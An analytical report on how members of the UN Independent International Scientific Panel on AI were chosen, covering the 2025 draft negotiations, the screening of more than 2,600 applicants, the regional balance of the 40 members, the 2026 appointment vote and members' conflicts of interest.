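# How members of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI are selected

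## What the Panel is and how governments settled who would choose it

The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence (the Panel) is a United Nations body of 40 experts that assesses research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The UN General Assembly, in which all 193 member states have a vote, created the Panel on 26 August 2025 through resolution A/RES/79/325 (the resolution) and appointed its first members in February 2026. They serve for three years in their personal capacity, not as representatives of a government, an employer or an institution.

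The UN General Assembly's resolution *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) gives the Panel a narrow task, which excludes military AI. Members synthesise and analyse existing research and publish one summary report a year. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so members can set out the evidence on AI and employment, for example, but not tell governments which laws to pass. They may add thematic briefs when they see a need.

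Each year the Panel presents its report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting for governments, companies, researchers and civil society that the Assembly created in the same resolution. The first Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the Panel's first report laid the groundwork for it, according to the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue is permanent, and the Assembly may decide whether to continue them when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement from which both come. In *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, Tony Oweke (2026) expects that review between October 2027 and August 2028, before the first members' terms end.

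The idea of a panel came from the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts that Secretary-General António Guterres convened in 2023. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, the Advisory Body recommended in September 2024 a scientific panel like those that assess climate change and atomic radiation. In its report, the Advisory Body proposed that the members be experts from many disciplines who would serve as volunteers and in their personal capacity. Governments took up the proposal the same month in the Global Digital Compact but left the terms for later. In November 2024 the President of the General Assembly asked the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, Maritza Chan Valverde and Héctor Gómez Hernández, to lead the negotiations as co-facilitators.

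Much of the argument that followed was about who would pick the experts. Oweke, now a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, represented the Group of 77 and China in those talks. The group is the UN negotiating bloc of developing countries and has more than 130 members. Oweke writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that any body between science and policy faces this difficulty. Governments tend to ignore findings from a group they have no part in, but nobody trusts the findings if governments control the group.

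### The drafts of 2025

The co-facilitators consulted governments in January and February 2025 and set out what they heard in the UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025). Its one sentence on selection called for open nominations overseen by a selection committee, but did not specify who would sit on that committee or who would appoint it. Over the next six months, the plan for who would choose the Panel's members changed three times, and the smaller conditions changed with nearly every draft.

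| Text (2025) | Who chooses | Nominations | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elements paper, 28 February | A selection committee oversees the process | Open | Geographical balance; gender, cultural and linguistic diversity |
| Zero draft, 19 March | Secretary-General appoints 20 experts; Assembly elects 40 advisers | For the 20 experts: from states, stakeholders and expert networks | Advisers' seats divided equally among the UN regional groups |
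| Rev1, 15 May | An Independent Appointment Committee of 20 appoints all 40 members | States nominate 10 members of the committee | A new Plenary on AI elects those 10; Secretary-General appoints the other 10 |
| Rev2, 4 June | Secretary-General recommends a "closed list" of 40; Assembly appoints | Open call; "due consideration" for nominations from states and others | Geographic and gender balance |
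| Rev3, 24 June | Secretary-General recommends a list of 40; Assembly appoints | As in Rev2 | At most two members per nationality; no UN employees |
| Rev4, 17 July | As in Rev3 | Open call; no "due consideration" clause | At most two per affiliation; no UN employees |
| Final text, 26 August | As in Rev3 | Open call; "due consideration" for nominations from states | At most two per nationality or affiliation; no UN employees |

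### Two committees, and the replies from industry and Oxford

In the zero draft, the first full text of the resolution, the co-facilitators split the Panel into two committees. The Secretary-General would appoint an Expert Committee of 20, and the Assembly would elect an Advisory Committee of 40, with eight seats for each of the UN's five regional groups of member states. According to the draft text reproduced in the International Chamber of Commerce's comments (ICC, 2025), the Expert Committee would define the research areas, choose the working group chairs from among its members and oversee every publication, while the Advisory Committee would "contribute". Governments would thus have elected two thirds of the members but had very little control over the people who directed the work.

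Business groups mostly accepted this structure but were concerned about whether people from companies could sit on the Panel. The ICC welcomed a small and agile Expert Committee, but it wanted the word "multidisciplinary" to cover the private sector, "where much of the expertise on AI lies". It also asked for an open application process for the Advisory Committee, so that individuals could put themselves forward. CCIA (2025), a trade association of computer, internet and telecommunications companies, went further and called industry representatives on the Panel essential. It inserted "multistakeholder" before each committee's name in its marked-up copy of the draft, and asked for clear mechanisms against "undue political interference" in the Panel's publications.

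The argument from expertise has some force. In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, written for Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) accepted that people in industry know things about AI's capabilities and risks that nobody else does, but they recommended that the Panel hear from companies through a separate industry council. Under their proposal, the experts writing the main report could not currently work in industry or government, or earn significant consulting income from either, though former employees could serve.

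Morse and her co-authors proposed that a council of 40 member states choose a committee of 15 to 20 experts. The Assembly would elect the council for three years, perhaps with three or four seats for each region and the rest open to any country, and by custom the leading AI powers would always have a seat. The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies would screen applications and propose a slate of experts for the council to approve. The proposal had precedents in other technical fields. At the International Civil Aviation Organization, for instance, a council of 36 states appoints the expert commission that deals with air navigation.

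Morse and colleagues reasoned that governments would be more inclined to use the findings of experts they had approved, while the screening would keep out officials and company staff. But they also wanted the council to approve the annual report and be able to rewrite passages by a two-thirds majority. Such power over the report is a far more direct form of influence than a vote on names, and it would have been hard to reconcile with the independence the proposal was meant to protect. Governments adopted something close to the first half of the plan, in which a UN office proposes experts and states approve them, but they gave the approval to the whole Assembly and left out any power over the report.

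### The appointment committee

The timeline in the UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue* lists five readings of the zero draft between 1 April and 12 May. The co-facilitators then dropped the two-tier structure. Rev1, the first revised draft, proposed a single Panel of 40. An Independent Appointment Committee would appoint the members, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), a summary by a civil society project on digital policy. Member states would nominate ten people to the committee, and the Secretary-General would appoint ten more. Neither half could outvote the other, and no government would vote directly on individual scientists.

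Rev1 also included a second new body, a Plenary on AI, which would operate under the General Assembly and meet twice a year. It would elect the states' ten committee members, discuss the Panel's work and give the Panel input. The main division among governments was over how much influence they should have on the Panel. By Oweke's account, developing countries wanted a greater role in nominating experts and a "tenuous link" through which governments could give the Panel administrative and governance guidance. Developed countries "fervently opposed any channel for potential government influence". Oweke does not link this dispute to a particular draft, but the Plenary on AI fits his description of what his side wanted. The Plenary also resembled the plenaries of member states at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and its counterpart for biodiversity, which decide those bodies'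 rules of procedure.

He was a party to the dispute, so his account of the other side deserves some caution, but public statements from both sides support its outline. The UN's report of the meeting where the Assembly adopted the resolution says that Denmark, speaking for the European Union, said the bloc had consistently put the Panel's scientific independence first. Iran, by contrast, said the selection of experts "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States", a position that Tech Policy Press' *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue But Questions Linger* criticised as a threat to the Panel's intended independence.

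The appointment committee stayed in the draft for less than three weeks. The co-facilitators removed it, along with the Plenary on AI, in Rev2, the second revision of the UN's *Terms of Reference and Modalities*. The Secretary-General would instead launch an open call for applications and recommend a "closed list" of 40 candidates for the Assembly to appoint.

This was simpler than Rev1, under which states would have had to set up a plenary and elect half of a committee before anyone could choose Panel members. The Secretary-General's staff also had recent experience assembling the High-Level Advisory Body, which Morse and colleagues had cited as a reason to trust them with the job. And a vote in the full Assembly would give the members a mandate from every government, which a committee of 20 could not.

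Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) was the sharpest public criticism of the change. The organisation, which works on human rights and digital policy, had counted the appointment committee among Rev1's "important improvements". It called Rev2 "a clear regression" with a "more state-centric" way of appointing members, and warned that purely state-led selection would undermine inclusive, transparent and balanced governance. That description is incomplete, because states gained the final vote on the names but lost their share in compiling them to the Secretary-General. The loss for people outside government is clearer, since Rev2 removed the ten committee seats that the Secretary-General could have filled with scientists or civil society figures.

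The Group of 77 and China objected to the same draft for nearly the opposite reason. By mid-June, Global Partners Digital reported, the Group had said it could not support the text. It wanted member states to have primacy in AI governance, and institutional arrangements that would help developing countries shape their own AI laws and policies. Nobody revived the committee after that, and negotiations turned to the conditions under which the Secretary-General would draw up his list.

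### Nationality, affiliation and "due consideration"

Three weeks later, in Rev3 of the UN's *Terms of Reference and Modalities*, the co-facilitators deleted the word "closed" and added two rules. No more than two members could share a nationality, and no employee of the UN system could serve. Oweke's account suggests a motive for excluding UN employees. UN agencies with overlapping mandates on AI compete for donors' money and lobby governments for a larger role, and member states wanted to limit the UN to administrative and logistical support. Yet the same governments left the Panel's composition to the UN Secretary-General.

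Rev4 of the UN's *Terms of Reference and Modalities*, issued on 17 July, set a limit of two members with the same affiliation and dropped the limit by nationality. This would have stopped a large company or university from placing a whole group of its staff on the Panel. But a country with many strong institutions could have supplied any number of members, as long as no more than two came from each. The co-facilitators also removed the clause requiring the Secretary-General to give "due consideration" to nominations from member states and others. They replaced it with a request to take into account candidacies from countries at varying levels of technological development, "including from developing countries". This looks like a poor exchange for the Group of 77, because a general assurance about where candidates came from replaced the only clause that gave governments a recognised part in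 putting them forward.

In a letter of 17 July, the co-facilitators, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), placed Rev4 under silence procedure until 1 p.m. the next day. Under this UN practice, a text counts as agreed unless a delegation objects before the deadline. At least one delegation evidently objected, because a fifth revision followed, dated 1 August, but it is unclear which or how many did. The final draft came on 18 August with the UN's *Letter from the President of the General Assembly* (2025).

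According to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* (2025), the most significant change between Rev4 and the final text concerned the Dialogue and had nothing to do with the choice of experts. Under Rev4, governments would have negotiated a declaration on AI governance. Under the final text, they would only hold consultations to agree on "common understandings". An earlier plan for a full Assembly resolution on AI governance had already been contentious, so the dispute that held up adoption may have been mainly about what governments would have to negotiate later.

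Paragraph 3, on selection, also changed, and two of the changes favoured governments that wanted a larger say. The limit of two members now applied to both nationality and affiliation. If each member counts under one nationality, a Panel of 40 must include people from at least 20 countries, and neither the United States nor China can hold more than two seats. The "due consideration" clause also returned, in a narrower form. In Rev2 and Rev3 it had covered nominations from member states "and other nominations", but in the final text it covers only those from member states. Anyone may answer the open call, but the Secretary-General has no equivalent duty to consider names put forward by a university or a scientific society. He has to consider the governments' nominees, though the paragraph does not oblige him to choose any of them.

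The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus on 26 August. The Group of 77 (2025), speaking through Iraq, said it had shown considerable flexibility and had stressed "meaningful participation in nomination processes" throughout. The restored clause is the only provision in paragraph 3 that directly addresses this demand, but the group did not say that the clause had won its support.

Opinions differ on how much governments settled. Oweke thinks that they could not agree on a fuller set of rules and "adopted a vague resolution out of political expediency". Global Solutions Initiative's *How to Make the UN's AI Modalities Resolution Count* praises a level of detail that is rare in multilateral agreements. Oweke was writing mainly about the Panel's working methods, which the resolution barely covers. On selection, both views are partly right. The numerical limits are exact, and the Secretary-General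 must publish his criteria, a condition that first appeared in Rev4. But paragraph 3 does not rank expertise, interdisciplinary perspective, geographical balance and gender balance in order of priority, and it does not assign anyone to read the applications. The Assembly receives 40 names for 40 seats, so it has no spare candidates, and there is no provision for what happens if it rejects a nominee.

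## From the open call to the list of 40: screening and regional balance

Guterres opened the call for candidates on 25 September 2025, a month after the Assembly adopted the resolution, and closed it on 31 October. Anyone with "outstanding expertise in AI and related fields" could apply, except UN employees. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* set no minimum degree, publication record or number of years in the field. It sought people from three areas:

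- AI itself, including machine learning, language, robotics, safety and security
- applied AI, in fields such as health, climate science, agriculture, transport and online misinformation
- related fields, such as ethics, rights, international law, public policy and the study of AI's effects on society and the economy

Applicants had to fill in an online form and email a CV of up to three pages, both in English, and anyone who missed either step was ineligible. The call gave governments no separate way to nominate candidates, so their nominees apparently had to apply like everyone else. The English requirement was probably a bigger obstacle for lawyers or social scientists who work in French, Arabic or Spanish than for computer scientists, who mostly publish in English.

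The post is unpaid, and the workload turned out to be heavy. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the Panel, told the Assembly in June 2026 that most members had two or three meetings a week, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*. A professor or company researcher can do this on an employer's salary, but someone who runs a small organisation or lives on consulting income would find it much harder. The resolution encourages donors to pay for travel by participants from developing countries, though for most members the time required is probably a greater burden than travel expenses.

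The selection criteria in the call repeated the conditions of paragraph 3 almost word for word, plus the list of fields. Readers could not tell from the call how much a strong publication record would matter compared with, for example, a nationality few other applicants shared.

### Screening by three UN bodies

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the 40 places, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel. That is about 65 applicants for each place. The UN announced the list a little over three months after the application deadline.

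In *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, Guterres credited an "independent review" by the ITU, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The review was not independent of the UN, though it may have been independent of governments and companies. The Office is part of Guterres's Secretariat, and its head, Amandeep Gill, is his special envoy. The same three bodies also supply the Panel's support staff, under Gill's coordination.

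Oweke writes that governments did not want to entrust the Office with the Panel's secretariat and preferred to draw on expertise from across the UN system. Because the ITU and UNESCO took part in the review, the Office at least did not screen the candidates alone.

The United Nations says it first assessed all candidates on their expertise, then identified the 40 by considering expertise together with interdisciplinary perspective, geographical and gender balance, the inclusion of developing countries, and nominations from member states. Paragraph 3 sets no order, so the UN itself decided to put expertise first. UN News (2026) reported that Gill described the choice similarly when he presented the list, saying that the experts were there for their globally recognised expertise and that geography and gender also played a part.

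This is a sensible order, but its effect depends on how demanding the first stage was. If 100 applicants passed it, the UN selected mainly on expertise, but if 1,500 did, it had a great deal of discretion in the second stage. The FAQ does not include the number who passed, any scores, a shortlist, the reviewers' names, or a breakdown of applicants by region, gender or field.

It also does not identify the members whom governments had nominated. The transcript in the United Nations' *General Assembly* of the debate on the list on 12 February 2026 points to two. Mexico's representative said that the computer scientist Carlos Coello Coello had been a candidate with the government's support. Ukraine's representative referred to "the expert nominated by the Russian Federation", who must be Andrei Neznamov, the only Russian on the list. Other governments may also have had nominees among the 40.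 Without the names of all government nominees, successful or not, it is impossible to tell whether the "due consideration" clause made any difference.

The United States complained in the same debate that the selection had taken place "behind closed doors". It also said that the UN had not consulted member states and UN agencies adequately, and that governments had too little time to find suitable candidates. Some of this is unconvincing, because two UN agencies took part in the review and five weeks was long enough for people in more than 140 countries to apply. The US also objected to the Panel's existence, so a more open process would probably not have won its support. But its complaint about secrecy was reasonable, since the UN has published very little about what happened between the application deadline and the list.

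### The 40 names

Guterres submitted the list on 4 February 2026 in a note to the Assembly, which UN Web TV's *General Assembly* identifies as document A/80/619. The UN has published few statistics about the list. Apart from the totals for women and men, the figures below are unofficial counts made for this report from the names, countries and short biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members*.

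The 40 members come from 37 countries, far more than the minimum of 20. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, the maximum, and every other country has one. A list published by IISD, a think tank that follows UN negotiations, also has 37 countries. However, Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the Panel, told the Assembly in June that there were 33.

The panel has 19 women and 21 men. The balance is less even within regions, with women making up five of the eight African members but only three of the ten from the Asia-Pacific group.

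Two universities have reached the limit of two members per affiliation. Adji Bousso Dieng and Aleksandra Korolova both work at Princeton, and Mennatallah El-Assady and Bernhard Schölkopf both work at ETH Zurich. The resolution does not specify whether a second job counts as an affiliation. This could matter in later rounds, because several members have more than one job. Silvio Savarese, for example, is chief scientist at the software company Salesforce and a professor at Stanford.

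Dual citizenship also makes nationality harder to count. Ressa is a citizen of both the Philippines and the United States, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*, but the UN lists her only under the Philippines. If both nationalities counted, the United States would exceed its limit of two members, because Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer already fill those places.

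The UN General Assembly did not define "the same nationality" in the resolution, but the UN evidently assigns each member to one country. Many researchers from developing countries acquire a second passport while working abroad. If every passport counted, some of them would be excluded whenever the US or another popular destination had filled its places. The UN has not explained whether the candidate or the reviewers decide which nationality counts. With only one nationality counted per member, a country could have any number of citizens on the Panel as long as no more than two were listed under that country.

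### Mostly computer scientists

On the list's range of disciplines, the biographies suggest that 32 of the 40 members work mainly in computer science, AI or data science. The other eight are:

- two physicists, Melahat Bilge Demirköz and Román Orús
- a physician, Bilal Mateen
- a philosopher, Mark Coeckelbergh
- a social scientist who studies children's rights online, Sonia Livingstone
- an economist, Leslie Teo
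- a specialist in AI governance, Neznamov
- a journalist, Ressa

Some of these members could be classified differently. Teo, for instance, now leads development of a large language model for Southeast Asia. At most five members come from social science, ethics, governance or the media, and none of the biographies mentions legal training.

In *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres emphasised the list's range, saying it covered machine learning, data governance, public health, cybersecurity, childhood development and human rights. It does cover these subjects, but very few members cover some of them. Livingstone is the only member whose biography mentions children, and Mateen is the only one with medical training.

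The imbalance is smaller than it looks from the job titles, because many of the computer scientists study AI's effects on people. Korolova's post at Princeton is in both computer science and public affairs, and Hoda Heidari's at Carnegie Mellon covers "societal computing" as well as machine learning. A computer scientist who measures discrimination in algorithms has relevant expertise on rights, but it differs from the expertise of a human rights lawyer or a labour economist.

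The Panel has few specialists in subjects other than AI itself, and its later work made this more important. Bengio told the Assembly that the members had formed seven working groups, only one of which covers advances in the science of AI. The others cover subjects such as economic implications, human rights and democracy, and child safety. The resolution allows the Panel to consult outside experts informally, and Bengio said it might set up a formal mechanism for doing so.

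### The regional count

The resolution calls for "balanced geographic representation" without defining it. One possible yardstick is each UN regional group's share of the 193 member states.

| UN regional group | Panel members | Share of Panel | Member states | Share of states | Seats if proportional to states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western European and Others | 15 | 37.5% | 29 | 15% | 6 |
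| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 25% | 54 | 28% | 11 |
| African | 8 | 20% | 54 | 28% | 11 |
| Latin American and Caribbean | 4 | 10% | 33 | 17% | 7 |
| Eastern European | 3 | 7.5% | 23 | 12% | 5 |

The "Others" in the first group include Australia, Canada and Israel. The count also includes the United States and Türkiye in that group, as the UN does for elections.

Western states have two and a half times as many seats as they would if seats were divided by the number of countries in each regional group, and every other group has fewer than its share. The Latin American and Caribbean group is the most underrepresented for its size, with members only from Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Saint Kitts and Nevis. If every region were due eight seats, as on the zero draft's Advisory Committee, Africa would have exactly its share and Asia-Pacific two seats too many. If seats were divided by population, Asia-Pacific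 would have far fewer than its share, since more than half of the world's people live there.

None of this shows that the reviewers favoured Western candidates. AI research is concentrated in a few rich countries and China, so Western applicants may have made up well over 37.5% of the pool. If they did, the selection corrected part of the imbalance. But they may also have made up less. The UN could settle this by publishing the number of applications from each region.

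### The Global South by nationality and by workplace

There is no official list of Global South countries. If the term covers Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, and the Asia-Pacific group without Japan and South Korea, 20 of the 40 members are nationals of Global South countries. That total includes two members from China and one each from the rich countries of Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Half the seats is a substantial share, but it is less than developing countries' share of UN member states, which is roughly two thirds.

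The picture changes when the count is by workplace. At least six of the 20 have their main listed post in Europe or North America:

| Member | Nationality | Main listed post |
|---|---|---|
| Tegawendé Bissyandé | Burkina Faso | University of Luxembourg |
| Adji Bousso Dieng | Senegal | Princeton University, United States |
| Mennatallah El-Assady | Egypt | ETH Zurich, Switzerland |
| Hoda Heidari | Iran | Carnegie Mellon University, United States |
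| Rita Orji | Nigeria | Dalhousie University, Canada |
| Alvitta Ottley | Saint Kitts and Nevis | Washington University in St. Louis, United States |

That leaves at most 14 members, or 35% of the Panel, working mainly in the Global South. The number may be lower, because Ressa divides her time between the news site Rappler in the Philippines and a professorship at Columbia University in New York, and Mateen works for PATH, a global health organisation with headquarters in Seattle. No member from a rich country has a main post in a developing one, so no moves in the other direction offset these departures.

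Africa is most affected, since four of its eight members work outside the continent. Four members are nationals of countries that the UN classes as least developed: Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Senegal and Uganda. Of these four, only Joyce Nakatumba-Nabende, who heads the AI centre at Makerere University in Uganda, has her main post in such a country. The United States gains most, since only two members count as American but seven have their main post there, or eight if Ressa's chair at Columbia is included.

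The sharpest criticism of the list is Envoy's *The Illusion of Inclusion*, an essay by a nuclear scientist who worked at the International Atomic Energy Agency and later founded an AI company. The author had seen officials from poorer countries rise to senior positions at the Agency while their countries' scientific institutions remained weak, and expects the same from the Panel. The author writes that such inclusion works through "individual mobility rather than systemic capacity".

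The essay's figures are less reliable than its argument. It claims that more than two thirds of the members come from the Global North or hold a second nationality there. Only half of the 40 members have a listed nationality from the Global North, so at least seven of the other 20 would need a second one for the claim to be true, and the essay names none of them. The claim would be much closer to the truth if it were about where members work, since at least 26 of them (65%) have their main post in the Global North.

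Bissyandé has made the best case for counting scientists who work abroad. He works in Luxembourg as a professor and, according to IDRC, a Canadian funder of research in developing countries, as chief scientist at a research centre. He also co-founded CITADEL, an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso. In comments published by AI4D (2026), a network of African AI laboratories, he described himself as anchored both in European research and in the "concrete realities of AI development in West Africa". Ressa made a similar point in June, when she called many of the members "hybrid" because they live in one country but move between several.

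There is also a practical reason to include them. Uganda's representative told the Assembly in June that developing countries lack the basic scientific infrastructure to evaluate advanced AI systems. Researchers from these countries often have to go abroad to do such work, so a rule that excluded them for leaving would have ruled out some of the strongest candidates from the Global South.

A seat for someone who has moved to Princeton or ETH Zurich does little for universities back in Senegal or Egypt. Researchers depend on their employers for computing power, data and students, and on funders who have their own priorities. Someone who left many years ago may also know less about how a hospital or ministry at home uses AI than a colleague who stayed. How far this applies varies from person to person. Bissyandé's biography includes an institution in his home country, while those of Dieng,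 El-Assady, Heidari and Ottley mention only their work abroad. They may have close ties at home that these short biographies leave out, but the UN has not published information about them.

Developing countries' governments have mostly been satisfied with the list. The Group of 77 supported it and recognised Guterres's efforts to ensure broad geographical representation. The group also said it had always wanted a transparent selection, but did not say that this one was. Mexico praised the geographical balance and said that Coello Coello would help bring in the scientific perspectives of the Global South. Iran, whose national on the list works in Pittsburgh, repeated that the selection should have been intergovernmental.

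By June, delegations' questions had shifted from the Panel's members to the evidence they would use. Ressa told the Assembly that the Global South was "very well represented" on the Panel. Indonesia nevertheless urged the Panel to engage researchers there, because AI research from developing countries remains limited, and Uganda asked how it would use local datasets and scientific expertise from Africa. The European Union asked a similar question about the research agendas of institutions with fewer resources. Choosing a different 40 members would have solved only part of this problem, because even members who all worked in the Global South would have to rely on literature that comes largely from elsewhere.

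## Appointment, co-chairs and conflicts of interest

The General Assembly appointed all 40 people on Guterres's list on 12 February 2026, eight days after he submitted it. The vote was 117 to 2, with Paraguay and the United States against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Another 72 member states did not take part. The panel members' terms began that day and end on 11 February 2029.

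The Assembly voted only because the United States requested a vote. It had adopted the resolution by consensus six months earlier, and at the February meeting it also filled two seats on the Joint Inspection Unit, a UN oversight body, without a vote, giving one of them to an American.

### Objections to the Panel and to one member

The American representative objected mainly to the Panel's existence. She called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

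This part of the objection is weak because the Panel cannot regulate anything and its reports must be non-prescriptive. It would be more reasonable to worry that the reports will influence the rules governments write later, but the Panel's supporters hope they will. The US complaint about secrecy in the selection has more substance. The US voted against the whole list, including its own two nationals, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer.

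Ukraine supported the Panel and had joined the European Union's statement welcoming it, but it abstained because of "serious reservations" about Russia's nominee, Andrei Neznamov. Its representative said that Neznamov had close links with Russian institutions and managed a leading state-owned bank, which raised concerns about a potential conflict of interest.

Neznamov is managing director of "Human-Centric AI" at Sberbank, according to the United Nations list of members, so he runs one area of the bank's work, not the whole bank. He also chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission. Ukraine's description was inexact, but its concern was legitimate, because his employer develops AI and belongs to a government with an interest in how the Panel assesses the technology.

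Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted the vote. Mexico also regretted it and praised the "reflection and diligence" behind the selection. In the remarks the UN reported, neither addressed Ukraine's concern. The European Union called on the members to uphold the Panel's scientific excellence and independence. The United Kingdom asked them to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and manage disagreements, and then to publish those procedures.

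### One vote for 40 people

Because the Assembly voted on the whole list, Ukraine could not oppose Neznamov without also withholding support from the other 39 members. Its abstention had no effect on his appointment. Even a government with a well-founded objection to one person could only state it in a speech or try to defeat the whole list. The vote was also not a measure of support for any particular member, since all 117 votes were for the list as a whole.

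The single vote also protected members from governments that might have opposed them for political reasons. With 40 separate votes, Ukraine's allies could have tried to remove the Russian member, and Russia could have responded by opposing theirs. A government could also have opposed members from its own country who had criticised it. Maria Ressa told the Assembly in June that the Philippine government was "no longer trying to jail me", according to the United Nations transcript.

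This protection is probably worth its drawbacks, but only if someone else checks individual candidates carefully. Under the resolution, the Secretary-General does this, in practice along with the three UN bodies that screened the applications.

### The co-chairs

The UN General Assembly left it to the Panel's members, not governments, to elect two co-chairs from among themselves, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The members may also elect up to three vice-chairs. They must consider geographical and gender balance in these choices.

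At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines as co-chairs. Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal, the founder of the Mila AI institute and co-president of LawZero, an AI safety non-profit. He received the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. Ressa co-founded the news site Rappler and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. The United Nations FAQ that reports their election does not mention a vote count or other candidates.

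The co-chairs meet the rule if Ressa, who is also a US citizen, counts as coming from the Philippines. This is reasonable in her case because Rappler is based there, but the same reading would allow a researcher who had spent a whole career in the United States to fill the developing-country position just by holding a developing country's passport.

The Panel does not appear to have chosen any vice-chairs. The UN's list of members showed none on 21 September 2026, and the resolution calls for "up to three", so the Panel need not have any. Oweke compares the co-chairs and vice-chairs to the bureaus that administer the rules of the UN's climate and biodiversity panels. He also expected them to draw up the Panel's procedures, which is a lot of work for the two co-chairs, who are unpaid.

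In practice the members have shared some of this work more widely. Bengio told the Assembly that each of the seven working groups had a volunteer facilitator, who kept the group on schedule but had no extra say in its decisions. After the members met in Madrid in April, they also formed a small editorial group to make urgent decisions about the report. It included at least one volunteer from each working group, and any member could attend its weekly meetings. The arrangement is open, but the resolution's requirement of regional and gender balance does not cover volunteers, who may be the people with the most time.

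### What members must disclose

Paragraph 2 of the resolution requires candidates to disclose all conflicts of interest, including financial, professional and personal interests that may affect their impartiality or independence. They must do this as part of their nomination and continue to do so once appointed. The wording is broad enough to cover a company salary, shares, a research grant or a seat on a government committee.

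A conflict of interest does not disqualify anyone. The resolution does not specify who reads the disclosures, how serious a conflict must be to require action, or when a member should stay out of a discussion. It also does not require the UN to publish what members disclose, although paragraph 11 calls for voluntary contributions "that are made public". The public can therefore find out which governments help pay for the Panel's meetings, but not whether a member owns shares in an AI company.

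The disclosures were part of the nomination, so the UN bodies that screened the candidates presumably saw them. In its description of the selection, the UN does not explain who assessed the disclosures or whether any candidate was rejected because of them.

In June the European Union asked how the Panel managed conflicts of interest in practice, since so many of its members had ties to large technology firms, AI developers or state research bodies. It also wanted safeguards to keep those organisations out of the Panel's internal deliberations. Pakistan also asked for safeguards because of big technology firms' role in AI research, and Uganda said the Panel must not be swayed by "competing national or commercial monopolies".

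Ressa replied that members' disclosures were ongoing and that the Panel had confidentiality arrangements, limited the roles of support staff and strictly limited who could see its documents and attend its meetings. Members raised concerns about undue influence openly among themselves.

Most of these measures keep outsiders away from the Panel's work and do much less about members' own conflicts of interest. Ressa did not mention recusal, which would require members to withdraw from decisions in which they had a stake, or independent review of the disclosures. Bengio said that every member had access to every working group's drafts and meetings. This helps people from different disciplines check each other's work, but it also lets members who work for AI companies follow the drafting of every chapter, including passages about their employers.

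The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes the Panel's members as "experts on mission", a status the UN gives to people who work for it without joining its staff. Each member has also promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. An employee of Meta or Sberbank who took orders from the company about the report would clearly break this promise. But a company does not usually need to give orders to influence an employee, since someone who hopes for a promotion or has savings in company shares already knows which findings would be unwelcome.

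### Members with company and government posts

Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large US technology firms but does not name them. They are almost certainly the first four in the table below, which is based on the UN's short biographies. At least four other members hold posts at businesses.

| Member | Nationality | Company | Post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | Ethiopia | Microsoft | Leads the AI for Good Lab in Kenya |
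| Joëlle Barral | France | Google DeepMind | Leads AI research and healthcare innovation |
| Maximilian Nickel | Germany | Meta | Research director |
| Silvio Savarese | Italy | Salesforce | Chief scientist |
| Andrei Neznamov | Russia | Sberbank | Managing director, Human-Centric AI |
| Román Orús | Spain | Multiverse Computing | Co-founder and chief scientific officer |
| Awa Bousso Dramé | Cabo Verde | CoastGIS | Chief executive |
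| Tuka Alhanai | United Arab Emirates | Ghamut | Founding partner |

These eight people make up a fifth of the Panel. Vukosi Marivate and Piotr Sankowski have also co-founded companies, but their biographies do not show whether they still have a role or financial stake in them. Jian Wang founded Alibaba Cloud and now directs Zhejiang Lab, a research institute in China. None of the 40 biographies lists a post at OpenAI or Anthropic.

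The limit of two members per affiliation restricts each company but not the industry as a whole. Twenty companies could fill every seat with two employees each, as long as the members had enough different nationalities. The nationality limit does not restrict American companies either, since none of the four members at large US firms counts as American.

Some members have roles in government policy. Yutaka Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office, and Qinghua Lu is a research director at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The resolution excludes UN employees but not government employees. A complete ban on government employees would have been hard to write, because professors at public universities are state employees in many countries. But someone who helps set a government's AI strategy has a much more direct stake in the Panel's findings on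 governance than a professor at a public university.

### Whether company employees should be on the Panel

The main argument for including people with apparent conflicts of interest is their expertise. The IAP, a network of the world's science academies, points out in its conflict-of-interest policy that the most competent people in a field often hold several positions. It says a post that looks like a conflict may bring "much needed insights and expertise" to a study, and that a member with one strong view may balance another. The IAP concluded that rigid standards would not work.

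This applies well to AI, because only a few companies train the most advanced models. But the Panel's task is to assess existing research, and a company employee may not be free to share unpublished results. Employees probably contribute most by helping others judge published claims, for example by explaining why a model is less useful than its test score suggests.

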